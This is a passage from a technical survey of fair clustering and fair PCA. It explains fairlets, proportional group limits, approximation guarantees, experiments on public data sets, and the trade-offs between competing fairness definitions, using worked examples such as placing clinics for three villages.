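If the user accepts a balance of $1/t'$, where $t'$ is a whole number above 1, a fairlet can contain one point of one colour and up to $t'$ points of the other. At a required balance of 0.5, for example, $t'$ is 2, and each fairlet is a pair or a trio. Matching is no longer enough because a point can have several partners.

Chierichetti and colleagues instead used *minimum-cost flow*, the problem of sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible when each link has a limited capacity and a price. In their network, blue points are suppliers and red points are customers. Every blue point must send at least one unit, every red point must receive at least one, and no point may handle more than $t'$. An extra source provides additional units to blue points that serve several customers, and an extra sink collects the surplus from red points that have several suppliers.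 Unneeded units go directly from the source to the sink at no cost. For k-median, sending a unit from a blue point to a red one costs the distance between them. For k-center, every link of length at most $\tau$ costs 1 and longer links are forbidden, so the program again searches for the smallest limit that works.

A minimum-cost flow links the points into stars. If a blue point is linked to two red points, and one of them is also linked to another blue point, then the link between the first blue point and that red point is unnecessary. Both would still have a partner without it, so removing it lowers the cost. Once no such links remain, each star has one point in the middle, linked to between one and $t'$ points of the other colour, and is a fairlet with a balance of at least $1/t'$.

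### How far from the optimum

The paper gives these approximation factors:

| | Perfect balance | Balance of at least $1/t'$ |
|---|---|---|
| k-center | 3 | 4 |
| k-median | $2+\sqrt{3}+\varepsilon$ | $t'+1+\sqrt{3}+\varepsilon$ |

They rest on the *triangle inequality*, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If a point $x$ belongs to a fairlet with centre $y$, and $y$ joins a cluster with centre $c$, then

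$$d(x, c) \leq d(x, y) + d(y, c).$$

The final cost is therefore at most the cost of the fairlets plus the cost of clustering their centres. In the example with eight points, these two costs are 1 and 4 for k-center, so the final cost is at most 5. It is 4 if the program chooses the best centre for each finished cluster.

OPT is the cost of the best balanced clustering. Without the balance requirement, the best clustering has a cost of at most OPT, and the greedy algorithm for k-center finds one with at most twice that cost. Chierichetti and colleagues argued that for perfect balance the fairlets add at most OPT, for a total of at most 3 times OPT. For lower balances, they could show only that the fairlets add at most twice OPT, for a total of at most 4 times OPT.

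Bercea and colleagues found a gap in the proof of the factor of 3. Two points in the same cluster are each within OPT of its centre, but they can be twice that distance from each other. Suppose there are red points at 0 and 1, two blue points at 2, and a single cluster. The best centre is the red point at 1, and OPT is 1. Any matching has to pair the red point at 0 with a blue point at 2, so the fairlets cost 2. The original proof therefore supports only a factor of 4. A simple change restores the factor of 3. Each pair may use any data point as its centre, even one outside the pair, and the program chooses its matching by the distance to that centre. In the example, the pair at 0 and 2 can then use the point at 1, so the fairlets cost 1.

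For k-median, perfect balance gives a factor of about 3.73, the sum of 1 for the fairlets and 2.73 for the ordinary algorithm. With lower balances, the factor grows with $t'$ because the point in the middle of a star may be far from the cluster's centre, and its distance can count once for each of up to $t'$ partners. This happens even though a lower balance is a weaker requirement and cannot increase the total distance in the best clustering.

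The ordinary algorithm's share of this total is also doubtful, because clustering the fairlet centres can cost more than OPT. With two red points at 1, blue points at 0 and 2, and again one cluster, the best k-median cost is 2. If the blue points act as fairlet centres, each counts twice, and clustering them costs at least 4 wherever the centre is. Later analyses give weaker guarantees. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (Backurs, Indyk and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the ordinary algorithm's factor by the size of a fairlet, giving about 6.5 for pairs. Bercea and colleagues reach about 4.7 with a different second step. They run the ordinary algorithm on all the points, then move each fairlet as a block to a centre that the algorithm chose for one of its members.

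### Why larger fairlets are hard to find

Matching finds the lowest-cost pairs quickly, but Chierichetti and colleagues proved that finding the fairlets with the lowest k-median cost is NP-hard when $t'$ is 3 or more. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about networks, which is like dividing pupils into groups of three so that one pupil in each group is friends with both of the others.

Each pupil is a red point, with friends at a distance of 1 and other pupils at a distance of 2. Each group adds one blue point, at a distance of 2 from every other point. Red points outnumber blue ones three to one, so a balance of 1/3 forces every fairlet to contain three pupils and one blue point. If one pupil in a fairlet is friends with both others, that pupil can be the centre, and the total distance to the centre is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Otherwise the total is at least 5. A program that could always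 find the fairlets with the smallest total distance could therefore also determine whether the school's plan was possible. The same construction shows that finding an optimal balanced k-median clustering is NP-hard for these values of $t'$.

The balance requirement makes even the preparatory step of finding the best fairlets hard, regardless of which clustering algorithm follows. In practice, this means accepting fairlets that may not be the best, as the flow method does.

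### Diabetes, Bank and Census

Chierichetti and colleagues tested the method on samples from three public data sets. Two of them, Bank and Census, come from the same sources as the Bank Marketing and Adult Income data that Zafar and colleagues used.

| Data set | Sample | Features include | Groups to balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,000 | Age, time in hospital | Women and men |
| Bank | 1,000 | Age, account balance | Married and unmarried clients |
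| Census | 600 | Age, education, capital gain, working hours | Women and men |

They required a balance of at least 0.5 and made between 3 and 20 clusters, using both clustering costs on each data set. Without the requirement, the balance was very low, and in four of the six combinations it fell to 0 as the number of clusters grew. Once the Bank data was split into 12 clusters with the k-median cost, three of them contained only one group. One would expect balance to fall with more clusters, because smaller clusters pick out finer differences between people and leave less room for a mix. The fairlet method kept the required balance throughout, but its clustering cost was higher.

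The paper shows the extra cost only in charts. As one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, it defines the price of fairness as a ratio but never reports that ratio. Backurs and colleagues later read some of the k-median costs off the charts and compared them with costs from their own fairlet method, described below. These are the figures for 20 clusters:

| Data set | Fairlets, 2017 | Final clusters, 2017 | Fairlets, Backurs | Final clusters, Backurs |
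|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9,836 | 9,909 | 2,971 | 4,149 |
| Bank | 546,000 | 555,000 | 524,000 | 603,000 |
| Census | 35.9 million | 36.5 million | 23.1 million | 24.1 million |

In the 2017 results, the objective value for the final clusters was at most 2% higher than for the fairlets. In ordinary clustering, this value falls as $k$ increases and reaches zero once every point has its own cluster. With fairlets, adding clusters eventually does little to lower it, because most of the remaining distance is between people in the same fairlet, whom the method never separates.

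Chierichetti and colleagues treated the fairlet cost as a lower bound on the cost of any balanced clustering. But only the lowest-cost fairlets give such a bound, and the flow method doesn't always find them. It calculates a star's cost by adding up the distances to its hub, even when another point would be a better centre. If a red hub at 10 has blue partners at 0 and 1, those distances add up to 19, although using the blue point at 1 as the centre would cost only 10. For Diabetes and Census, Backurs and colleagues found balanced clusterings with costs well below the supposed bound. The two teams drew different samples and may have used different features, so the sizes of the gaps are only a rough guide. Some of the apparent cost of fairness in the 2017 charts may come from mediocre fairlets.

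Another weakness of the Census test is that nearly all of the distance must come from capital gain and "fnlwgt", the weight that the census bureau gives a record to show how many people it represents. A total of 36.5 million for 600 people is an average distance of about 60,000, far more than differences in age, education or weekly hours could produce. The experiment confirms that the method works on real numbers, but clusters of people with similar sampling weights are of little use. The reviewers liked the theory but considered the experiments the paper's weakest part.

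### Faster fairlets

The 2017 samples were small because the flow method is slow. Its running time grows faster than the square of the number of points, so clustering ten times as many points takes more than a hundred times as long. Backurs and colleagues reduced the running time so that it grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

The method lays a randomly shifted grid over the data and repeatedly divides each cell into smaller ones until the cells are tiny. Starting with the largest cells, it finds the fewest points that must leave each smaller cell for the rest to be balanced. Suppose a cell has two halves, one with five red points and three blue, the other with three red and five blue, and the user wants perfect balance. Two red points leave the first half, two blue points leave the second, and these four form two fairlets. The program then pairs the remaining points within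 each half in the same way, so it matches distant points only when balance requires it.

The method also accepts any ratio as the required balance, whereas the flow method accepts only 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the data contain nine red points for every ten blue ones, for example, a user of the flow method could require a balance of 0.5 but not 0.8.

| Data set | Points | Required balance | Time for fairlets | Total time, 20 clusters |
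|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,520 | 0.5 | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Census | 32,560 | 0.45 | 5 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Diabetes | 101,765 | 0.8 | 7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 1990 census | 2,458,285 | 0.5 | 349 seconds | 750 seconds |

The full Census data could not reach a balance of 0.5 because they contain more than twice as many men as women. The method is faster but has a weaker guarantee, which worsens slowly with the number of points and steeply with the numbers in the required ratio. This seems to matter little in practice, since in the earlier comparison the final clusters had a higher clustering cost than the 2017 clusters only on Bank, by about 9%.

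Other researchers extended fairlets to new problems. *Fair Correlation Clustering* (2020) uses them for data in which pairs of items are marked as similar or different. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) obtains exact ratios between any number of groups by leaving some points out. With 49 red and 51 blue points and a required ratio of one to one, it would exclude two blue points and cluster the other 98. The algorithm has an approximation factor of 14 and runs in roughly quadratic time. Leaving out points may be harmless in a statistical analysis, but it doesn't work for a city assigning children to schools, because every child needs a place.

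### Balanced clusters without fairlets

Grouping people into fairlets fixes who will stay together before the final clusters are known. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, argue that this loses information and makes the clusters worse. Their methods start with provisional centres, assign people to them while keeping the total distance as small as the required balance allows, move each centre to the average position of its cluster, and repeat. For very large data sets, they first merge nearby people into representatives, which need not be balanced. On nearly 2.5 million records, this produced better clusters than the method of Backurs and colleagues in 99.7% less time. The comparison used squared distances, which somewhat favours the newer method because Backurs and colleagues designed theirs for k-median. The newer methods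 are also heuristics, with no guarantee of how close they come to the optimum.

Bercea and colleagues also begin with ordinary centres but guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the optimum. They first allow the program to split a person between several clusters, which makes the best balanced assignment easy to calculate, and then round the fractions to whole people. For k-median, the total distance from people to their centres is at most 4.675 times the optimum, for any required balance and number of groups. The rounding can leave each group's count in a cluster off by up to one person. Vakilian objects that this error, though harmless in a large cluster, can remove a group entirely from a small one.

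Vakilian's own algorithm never violates the required balance and handles any number of groups. The largest group in each cluster may be at most $t$ times the size of the smallest. The algorithm takes the centres of an ordinary clustering and gives each one a quota $h$, so that its cluster must contain at least $h$ and at most $th$ people from every group. If $t$ is 2 and the quota is 3, a cluster may have 3, 5 and 4 people from three groups, but not 2, 5 and 4, because the first group would fall below the quota. The algorithm arranges the centres in a tree, with nearby centres on the same branch, and chooses the quotas branch by branch so that few people have to move far.

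The expected k-median cost is at most a constant multiple of $\log k$ times the optimum, whereas the fairlet guarantee grows in proportion to $t$. A guarantee better than $\log k$ would also improve on the best known solution to a problem about centres with limited capacity, on which researchers have been stuck for decades. The result is theoretical, and for two groups and a required balance of 0.5, the fairlet factor is already a small constant. The advantage is greatest with many groups, such as when balancing every combination of sex, race and age band, since each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups.

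## Proportional clusters and what they protect

Chierichetti and colleagues presented their method as a way to cluster data while respecting the p%-rule. However, the p%-rule compares rates, while balance compares counts, so a cluster can satisfy one and fail the other. The p%-rule can be applied to clustering by treating assignment to cluster C as the outcome. For example, a data set might contain 600 red points and 300 blue ones.

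| Cluster | Balance | Red points assigned to it | Blue points assigned to it | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 red, 200 blue | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 200 red, 100 blue | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first cluster is perfectly balanced, but a blue point is twice as likely as a red one to be in it. Red and blue points are equally likely to be in the second cluster, even though its balance is only 0.5.

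### Counts and rates

Write $R$ and $B$ for the numbers of red and blue points in the data, and $r$ and $b$ for the numbers in one cluster. Then

$$\frac{b/B}{r/R} = \frac{b}{r} \times \frac{R}{B}.$$

The ratio of rates equals the ratio of counts times $R/B$, which is 2 in the example. The two measures therefore agree on every cluster only when the groups are the same size.

When groups differ in size, a balance requirement is much looser in one direction than in the other. Suppose a dataset has 600 red points and 300 blue ones, and the user requires a balance of 0.25. A cluster may then have anywhere from a quarter as many blue points as red ones to four times as many, so the blue rate (the share of all blue points that are in the cluster) can be anywhere from half the red rate to eight times it. For example, a cluster of 20 red and 80 blue points and a cluster of the remaining 580 red and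 220 blue both meet the requirement, but a blue point is eight times as likely as a red one to be in the smaller cluster.

Vakilian compares limits on group counts to the four-fifths rule, but notes that the legal rule concerns rates. Applied to counts, the rule would require a balance of 0.8. No clustering of these 900 points could reach that. Even a single cluster of all 900 falls short, although its ratio of rates is exactly 1.

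A cluster is exactly *proportional* if each group's share of the cluster equals its share of the data. Bayes' theorem connects these shares to the rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{blue} \mid C)}{P(\text{blue})} = \frac{P(C \mid \text{blue})}{P(C)}.$$

The left side is 1 if the blue share of the cluster matches the blue share of the data. The right side is 1 if blue points join the cluster at the same rate as other points. Every cluster is therefore proportional exactly when cluster and colour are statistically independent, which is the clustering version of demographic parity.

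### Limits on each group's share

In *Privacy preserving clustering with constraints*, Rösner and Schmidt (2018) required every cluster to have the same group proportions as the data, for any number of groups. With groups of 500, 300 and 200 people, the smallest possible cluster has 5, 3 and 2 members from the respective groups, and any larger cluster has a multiple of these numbers. Their algorithm builds fairlets of this smallest size by dividing one group into sets of the right number and then matching people from the other groups to each set. For k-center, the longest distance from a person to their cluster's center is at most 14 times the optimum, a factor that Bercea and colleagues later reduced to 5.

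As with the earlier 49 red and 51 blue points, exact proportions can leave a single cluster as the only option. Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Algorithms for Clustering*, therefore let the user set a lower and an upper limit on each group's share:

$$\beta_i\,|C| \;\leq\; |C \cap G_i| \;\leq\; \alpha_i\,|C|.$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of people in the cluster and $|C \cap G_i|$ is the number of them who belong to group $i$. The lower limit keeps a minority from being nearly absent from a cluster, and the upper limit keeps any group from dominating it. The groups may overlap, since each person has a sex, a race and an age. Bercea and colleagues independently proposed similar limits for groups that do not overlap.

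With two groups, requiring a balance of at least 0.5 means that each group must make up between one third and two thirds of every cluster, whatever its share of the data. Bera and colleagues instead tied the limits to each group's share of the data. In most of their experiments, a group's share of each cluster had to be between 80% and 125% of its share of the data, which they describe as the common interpretation of the 80%-rule.

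By the equation above, these limits keep a group's rate of assignment to a cluster between 0.8 and 1.25 times the overall rate. This is much closer to the p%-rule than balance is, but the overall rate includes the group itself, whereas the p%-rule compares the two groups directly. With 600 red and 300 blue points, for example, a cluster of 70 red and 50 blue is just within the limits, because its blue share of 41.7% is 1.25 times the overall blue share of 33.3%. The cluster contains 11.7% of all red points and 16.7% of all blue points, a ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

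Separate limits for women and for Black people do not protect Black women, for the same reason that separate impact ratios do not. The user can add Black women as another group, but each added group requires two more limits. Vakilian warns that it is easy to choose a set of limits that no clustering can satisfy.

### Clustering first and reassigning afterwards

Bera and colleagues' method first clusters the data with an ordinary algorithm that ignores groups. It then keeps the cluster centres and reassigns people to them, keeping distances as small as the limits allow.

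The second step uses a *linear programme*, a problem in which both the cost and the constraints are weighted sums. Let $x_{v,f}$ be the fraction of person $v$ assigned to centre $f$. For k-median, the program minimises

$$\sum_{v,f} d(v,f)\,x_{v,f},$$

subject to the limits at every centre and the condition that each person's fractions add up to 1. Even deciding whether any assignment of whole people meets the limits exactly is NP-hard, so the program solves the fractional version and rounds the result, as Bercea and colleagues do.

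It may seem surprising that centres chosen without regard to groups are good enough. To see why, take the best fair clustering and move each of its clusters, as a block, to the nearest ordinary centre. Blocks that meet the limits still meet them after they merge. Suppose person $v$ has the centre $f^*$ in the best fair clustering and $f$ in the ordinary one, and moves with the block to $f'$. Then

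$$d(v,f') \leq d(v,f^*) + d(f^*,f') \leq d(v,f^*) + d(f^*,f) \leq 2\,d(v,f^*) + d(v,f).$$

The middle step holds because $f'$ is the ordinary centre nearest to $f^*$. Summing over everyone gives a total of at most twice the objective value of the best fair clustering, plus that of the ordinary one. If the ordinary algorithm has an approximation factor of $\rho$, the total is at most $\rho + 2$ times the optimum. The linear programme does at least as well as this imaginary reassignment.

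Rounding can push a group's count in a cluster past its limit by up to $4\Delta + 3$ people, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of groups that any one person belongs to. With limits by sex and race, $\Delta$ is 2, so the maximum is 11 people. If the groups don't overlap, a simpler rounding method reduces the maximum to 3.

The rounding method of Bercea and colleagues limits the error in both a cluster's total size and its count of each group. Their example has a majority of 500 people and 50 minorities of 10 people each. A proportional cluster of 100 has 50 people from the majority and one from each minority. After rounding, at most one minority can be missing from the cluster.

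In practice, the errors are far below the theoretical maximum. Bera and colleagues used k-means, which minimises the sum of squared distances, to cluster three data sets with limits on two sensitive attributes at once. The table shows the largest number of people by which any group missed its limit in any cluster, when the data were divided into 2 to 10 clusters.

| Data set | People | Ordinary clustering | After reassignment |
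|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,521 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Census | 32,561 | 773 | 1.1 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 192 | 2.3 |

The reassignment raised the clustering cost by at most 15%, and by at most 6% on the credit card data. The ordinary clusters in that dataset were badly lopsided, but their centres were evidently already well placed.

The method also appears to achieve a much lower k-median objective than fairlets. On samples of the same size as in the 2017 experiments, with 20 clusters, the objective was 243,000 on Bank, against 555,000 for the original fairlets, and 4.2 million on Census, against 36.5 million. The samples differed, and Bera and colleagues allowed small violations, so the exact improvement is uncertain. Their Census features also include the sampling weight that made the earlier Census results hard to interpret.

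Limits on one attribute only sometimes help balance clusters by another. On Census, limits by race also kept the sexes well mixed, while limits by sex left the races unevenly spread across clusters. On Bank, limits by marital status left clients with a credit default unevenly spread. Applying both sets of limits often worsened the clustering objective only slightly more than applying one.

### The best guarantees by late 2026

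*Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means* (Funk, Hennes and colleagues, 2026) lists the best known approximation factors for clustering with limits on the shares of non-overlapping groups. The table combines some of its figures with newer results. "Error" means the number of people by which a group can miss its limit.

| Clustering cost | Requirement | Factor | Error |
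|---|---|---|---|
| k-center | Exact proportions | 5 | 0 |
| k-center | Limits on shares | 3 | 1 |
| k-median | Limits on shares | $4+\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| k-means, fixed number of features | Limits on shares | $3+\varepsilon$ | 2 |
| k-median | Limit on the ratio of any two groups | multiple of $\log k$ | 0 |
| k-means | Limit on the ratio of any two groups | multiple of $k \log k$ | 0 |

For k-means with any number of features, Funk and colleagues give a factor of 10.66 for the method of Bera and colleagues, which looks too low. The $\rho+2$ guarantee applies to the square root of the k-means cost, so the factor for the cost itself is $(2+\sqrt{\rho})^2$. With the ordinary algorithm that Funk and colleagues cite, this is about 19.5.

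The $3+\varepsilon$ result comes from Cheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A (3 + ε)-Approximation for Fair k-Means and a Matching Lower Bound*. Their algorithm meets the limits exactly if a person can be split between clusters, and only rounding introduces the error of up to two people. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 3 unless P = NP, even for points on a line. Ordinary k-means on a line has a fast exact solution, so the fairness limits cause all the difficulty here.

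The proof uses sets of pairs of heavy points, with the points in each pair one unit apart and one centre too few for each set. If the shortage can be confined to a single pair, its two points share a centre at their midpoint, and the clustering objective is half the weight of one point. If the group limits mean the shortage must be spread over many pairs, the objective approaches one and a half times that weight, three times as much. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The construction needs many overlapping groups, so a better approximation factor may be possible for two groups that do not overlap.

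The last two rows of the table are for Vakilian's quota method. *Fair Representation Clustering with Several Protected Classes* (2022) described finding the best possible fast algorithm for limits on shares as one of the main open questions in the field. Vakilian's result does not settle this question, because the method limits the ratio between groups, and it is unclear whether the same technique works for shares.

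### What equal proportions guarantee

Clusters affect people only when someone uses them to make a decision. The best argument for proportional clusters is that they protect against disparate impact in any later decision that treats each cluster as a unit. Suppose an employer interviews everyone in certain clusters. Each group's selection rate is then the sum of its rates of assignment to those clusters. If the clusters are exactly proportional, these sums are equal across groups, whichever clusters the employer picks. If the ratio of the groups' rates is at least 0.8 in every cluster, it is also at least 0.8 for any combination of clusters.

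This is similar to the certificate that Feldman and colleagues wanted for features. It is useful when the person doing the clustering can't know how others will use the clusters. A balance requirement gives no such assurance when the groups differ in size. An employer that interviewed only the cluster of 20 red and 80 blue people would have an impact ratio of 0.125.

The protection disappears once a decision depends on anything besides the cluster. If the employer takes the 60 people with the highest test marks from a cluster of 200 red and 100 blue, all 60 may be red. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Fair Clustering* that two fair steps in a row do not necessarily produce a fair result. Bercea and colleagues describe a deliberate abuse, in which someone who wants a school full of boys meets the required ratio by assigning girls who are very unlikely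 to attend.

Mixing groups can also hide important differences between them. Dickerson and colleagues criticise the use of the Diabetes data in fairlet experiments because illness may progress differently across groups. Clusters that must contain the same mix of patients could lead a doctor to miss these differences.

In elections, proportional clusters can guarantee that a minority loses. Suppose 100 voters, 40 of them blue, live in five districts of 20, and everyone votes for a candidate of their own colour. If the districts are proportional, blue voters have 8 of the 20 votes in each and win no districts. *Fair Clustering with Minimum Representation Constraints* (2024) instead requires each group to reach a minimum level in a chosen number of clusters. If blue voters must be a majority in two districts, 11 in each is enough, and the other 18 can be in any district.

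### Two clinics for three villages

Proportional representation is one of several competing requirements, which can lead to very different plans. Suppose a health authority can open two clinics, each in one of three villages along a road. West, at kilometre 0, has 45 red residents. Middle, at kilometre 10, has 45 red residents. East, at kilometre 16, has 10 blue residents. The table shows the plan with the shortest total distance under each requirement.

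| Requirement | Clinics | Average distance, red | Average distance, blue | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | West, Middle | 0 km | 6 km | 60 km |
| Proportional clusters | West, Middle | 0 km | 11 km | 110 km |
| Proportional outcomes, identical clinics | West, Middle | 0 km | 6 km | 60 km |
| Lowest average for the worse-off group | West, East | 3 km | 0 km | 270 km |
| No distance more than twice another | Middle, East | 8 km | 6 km | 780 km |

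Proportional clusters require each clinic to serve nine red patients for every blue one. The arrangement with the least travel leaves the clinics where they are and sends five of the ten blue residents past Middle to West. This nearly doubles the blue group's average journey, while no red resident has to travel.

Dickerson and colleagues warn about this problem. Researchers usually report how much a fairness requirement adds to the total cost, but almost never how much it adds for each group. Proportional clusters could also realistically lead to long journeys, because race often correlates with where people live. A mixed intake might be worth some extra travel in a school, but it is hard to see what patients gain from one in a clinic, unless the authority would otherwise neglect a clinic that only blue residents use.

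#### Proportional outcomes

*Fair Labeled Clustering* applies the limits to each outcome instead of each cluster. If the two clinics offer the same care, everyone receives the same outcome, so the ordinary plan passes. If only West has a specialist, each clinic counts as a separate outcome, and the rule is as strict as requiring proportional clusters.

The approach helps most when many clusters share a few outcomes. Suppose an employer sorts applicants into 20 clusters, examines the central application in each, and marks every cluster "hire", "short-list" or "reject". It can require proportional representation among the people marked "hire" without constraining the rejected clusters. If the proportions must be exact, this is demographic parity with "hire" as the favourable outcome. The approach also avoids moving people to distant clusters merely to improve the mix. *Fair Labeled Clustering*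 suggests that requiring strict proportions in every cluster may worsen the clustering so much that an organisation keeps its ordinary clusters and defends them as a business necessity.

The calculation is also easier. With fixed centres and a small number of groups and outcomes, a program can find the exact optimum in a reasonable time by trying every possible number of people for each outcome. The same task with limits on every cluster is NP-hard. But someone has to know the outcomes before the program assigns people. The requirement also does not account for distance, so the blue residents still travel 6 km.

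#### Equal cost

*Socially fair clustering* addresses distance directly. It minimises the average distance of whichever group is worse off:

$$\max_{h} \frac{1}{|G_h|} \sum_{v \in G_h} d(v, c(v)).$$

In the example, this moves a clinic from Middle to East. The 10 blue residents no longer travel, but 45 red residents now travel 6 km. Because the formula compares group averages, a kilometre for one blue resident counts as much as a kilometre for nine red ones. Someone concerned with past neglect of East may accept that, but a planner who cares equally about every patient would not. The averages also don't show that everyone who travels lives in Middle. Dickerson and colleagues add that equal distances do not help much if the nearby clinic is bad.

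#### Individual guarantees

*Equitable* clustering compares people instead of groups. Nobody's distance may be more than $\alpha$ times that of anyone comparable. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and all 100 residents count as comparable. Then nobody can use a clinic in their own village, because their distance would be zero and everyone else's would have to be zero too. The plan with the shortest total distance sends Middle's residents to the clinic in East, and East's and West's residents to the clinic in Middle. Everyone travels between 6 and 10 km, and the total distance is 13 times what it was.

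This plan is absurd, and Dickerson and colleagues constructed similar cases, including one in which two clusters swap centres. If only people in the same village count as comparable, the ordinary plan satisfies the guarantee unchanged. The guarantee is therefore only as sensible as the choice of who counts as comparable, just as Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness depends on its measure of distance.

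Bera and colleagues mention another guarantee, which entitles any reasonably large set of people to choose a centre for themselves. With two clinics, a natural threshold is half the population, so the ten people in East would be too few to claim one.

#### Weighing distance against mixing

The user can't simply impose all these conditions together, because proportional clusters conflict with several of the conditions based on distance. Dickerson and colleagues would rather start from an explicit account of what people gain. In one example, each person's welfare is

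$$(3 - \text{distance}) + 3 \times \text{balance of the cluster},$$

so people value both a short journey and a mixed cluster. The example has two equally large regions. Mixing the groups requires a journey of 7 units in one region but only 1 or 2 in the other. Proportional clusters everywhere give each group an average welfare of at most 2, because the long journeys cancel out the benefits of mixing. Socially fair clustering mixes nobody and also gives at most 2. Mixing the groups only where the journeys are short gives both groups at least 3.

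The weights in this formula are arbitrary, and a real authority would have to find out how much its residents value each thing. Few researchers have done such work. Dickerson and colleagues single out one exception, a 2023 study of polling places in Florida and North Carolina that used fair-clustering methods to reduce racial disparities in access to voting.

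## Projections, summaries, rankings and outlier detection

Programs can also work without labels when they condense a long list of features, pick sample images, rank candidates or flag unusual insurance claims. Researchers have written a separate version of demographic parity for each of these tasks because their outputs differ.

### Principal component analysis

Large data sets often have hundreds of overlapping features. *Dimension reduction* replaces them with a few new numbers per person, usually by *principal component analysis* (PCA). Each new number is a weighted sum of the old features and gives the person's position along a line through the data. If only one number is kept, PCA picks the line along which people vary most.

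Let $x$ be a person's features, measured from the average, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$|x|^2 = (u \cdot x)^2 + |x - (u \cdot x)u|^2.$$

Averaged over everyone, the first term on the right is the variance that the line keeps, and the second is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between people and their positions on the line. The left side doesn't depend on $u$, so the line that keeps the most variance also has the smallest error.

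Suppose eight people have two features each, income and a test mark.

| | Income | Test mark |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Group B | −2, −2, −4, −4 | 2, −2, 2, −2 |

Income has a variance of 10, the test mark has a variance of 2.5, and the two are uncorrelated. PCA keeps income, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. Income also reveals everyone's group, because it is above zero for everyone in group A and below zero for everyone in group B.

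### Hiding the group in a projection

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, proposed that nobody should be able to infer a person's group from the reduced data. Write $\Pi(x)$ for the reduced data and $h$ for a classifier with threshold $t$ that tries to guess the group. The reduction is fair to within $\Delta$ if

$$\bigl| P(h(\Pi(x),t)=1 \mid A) - P(h(\Pi(x),t)=1 \mid B) \bigr| \leq \Delta$$

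for every threshold and every classifier in some chosen family. The same limit then applies to any classifier from that family that predicts something else, such as repayment, so its selection rates cannot differ by more than $\Delta$. This is close to the certificate that Feldman and colleagues based on the balanced error rate, except that it covers only the chosen family.

Olfat and Aswani reduce $\Delta$ by requiring the projected groups to have nearly equal means and, optionally, similar spreads. They solve this problem as a *semidefinite programme*, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) gives a faster method for the means, which deletes the direction in which the two groups' means differ and runs ordinary PCA on what is left. The semidefinite programme took more than 2,000 seconds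 with 100 features, while the faster method took at most half a second even with 800.

In the example, the two groups' average incomes are 3 and −3, and their average test marks are both 0. Projected onto a line at an angle $\theta$ to the income axis, the averages are $6\cos\theta$ apart, which is zero only at 90 degrees. If the projected averages must be equal, the program therefore has to discard income and keep the test mark, which accounts for only 20% of the variance.

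Even then, the marks reveal each person's group, because they are uncorrelated with it but not independent of it. Group A's marks are 1 and −1 and group B's are 2 and −2, so checking whether a mark is more than 1.5 from zero identifies everyone's group correctly. An ordinary cut-off that selects everyone above 1.5 takes half of group B and nobody from group A, an impact ratio of zero.

Kleindessner and colleagues identify one special case in which equal means are enough. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same variances and correlations between features, matching the means makes the projected distributions identical. In general, there may be no projection of the required size that makes the data independent of group membership.

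Olfat and Aswani measured the remaining gap on 15 data sets, keeping five dimensions of each. The table gives the results for two of the data sets. A gap of 1 means that a classifier can identify the group perfectly. In the wine data, an attribute of the wine served as the group.

| Data set | Requirement | Variance kept | Gap, straight boundary | Gap, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | None | 50% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
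| Wine | Equal means | 37% | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Wine | Equal means, similar spread | 10% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Adult Income | None | 11% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Adult Income | Equal means | 9% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Adult Income | Equal means, similar spread | 5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On both data sets, equal means did much more to stop classifiers with straight boundaries than those with curved ones. Matching the spread helped with both kinds, but it removed most of the remaining variance in the wine data. But on a set of recidivism records, matching the spread raised the gap for curved boundaries from 0.16 to 0.21.

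Olfat and Aswani also tried using the method to prepare data for clustering. Health insurers are interested in data from activity trackers, but an insurer that sets prices by activity pattern may end up setting them by age. They took a week of movement data from about 6,000 American women, about 36% of whom were over 40, reduced it to five dimensions and formed three clusters. The last column gives the ratio between the rates at which women over and under 40 were placed in a cluster, for the cluster where that ratio was lowest.

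| Requirement | Over 40 in each cluster | Lowest ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43%, 33%, 9% | 0.17 |
| Equal means | 34%, 39%, 33% | 0.89 |
| Equal means, similar spread | 36%, 36%, 37% | 0.95 |

The clusters were nearly proportional, although the clustering algorithm itself had no fairness constraint. The ordinary clusters differed mainly in activity after 3 p.m., while the fairer ones differed mainly in activity during the working day. The researchers didn't test whether the fairer clusters still predicted medical costs, which an insurer would want to know.

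### Equal reconstruction error

"Fair PCA" also has a quite different meaning. In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) noticed that PCA reproduced photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even when they sampled both sexes equally. They wanted a projection that describes both groups about equally well, and they state that they do not aim to hide the sensitive attribute.

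Some groups are harder to summarise than others, whatever the projection. Samadi and colleagues therefore count only a group's *loss*, the extra error from using a shared projection instead of the group's own best one. For two groups, their method minimises the larger average loss, and they proved that the two average losses are equal at the optimum.

The eight people above show how much the two aims differ. Income is the best single line for each group alone, so projecting onto income gives both groups a loss of zero. This projection is perfectly fair by this standard, but it reveals everyone's group. Projecting onto the test mark, which equal means required, gives an average loss of 9 for group A and 6 for group B.

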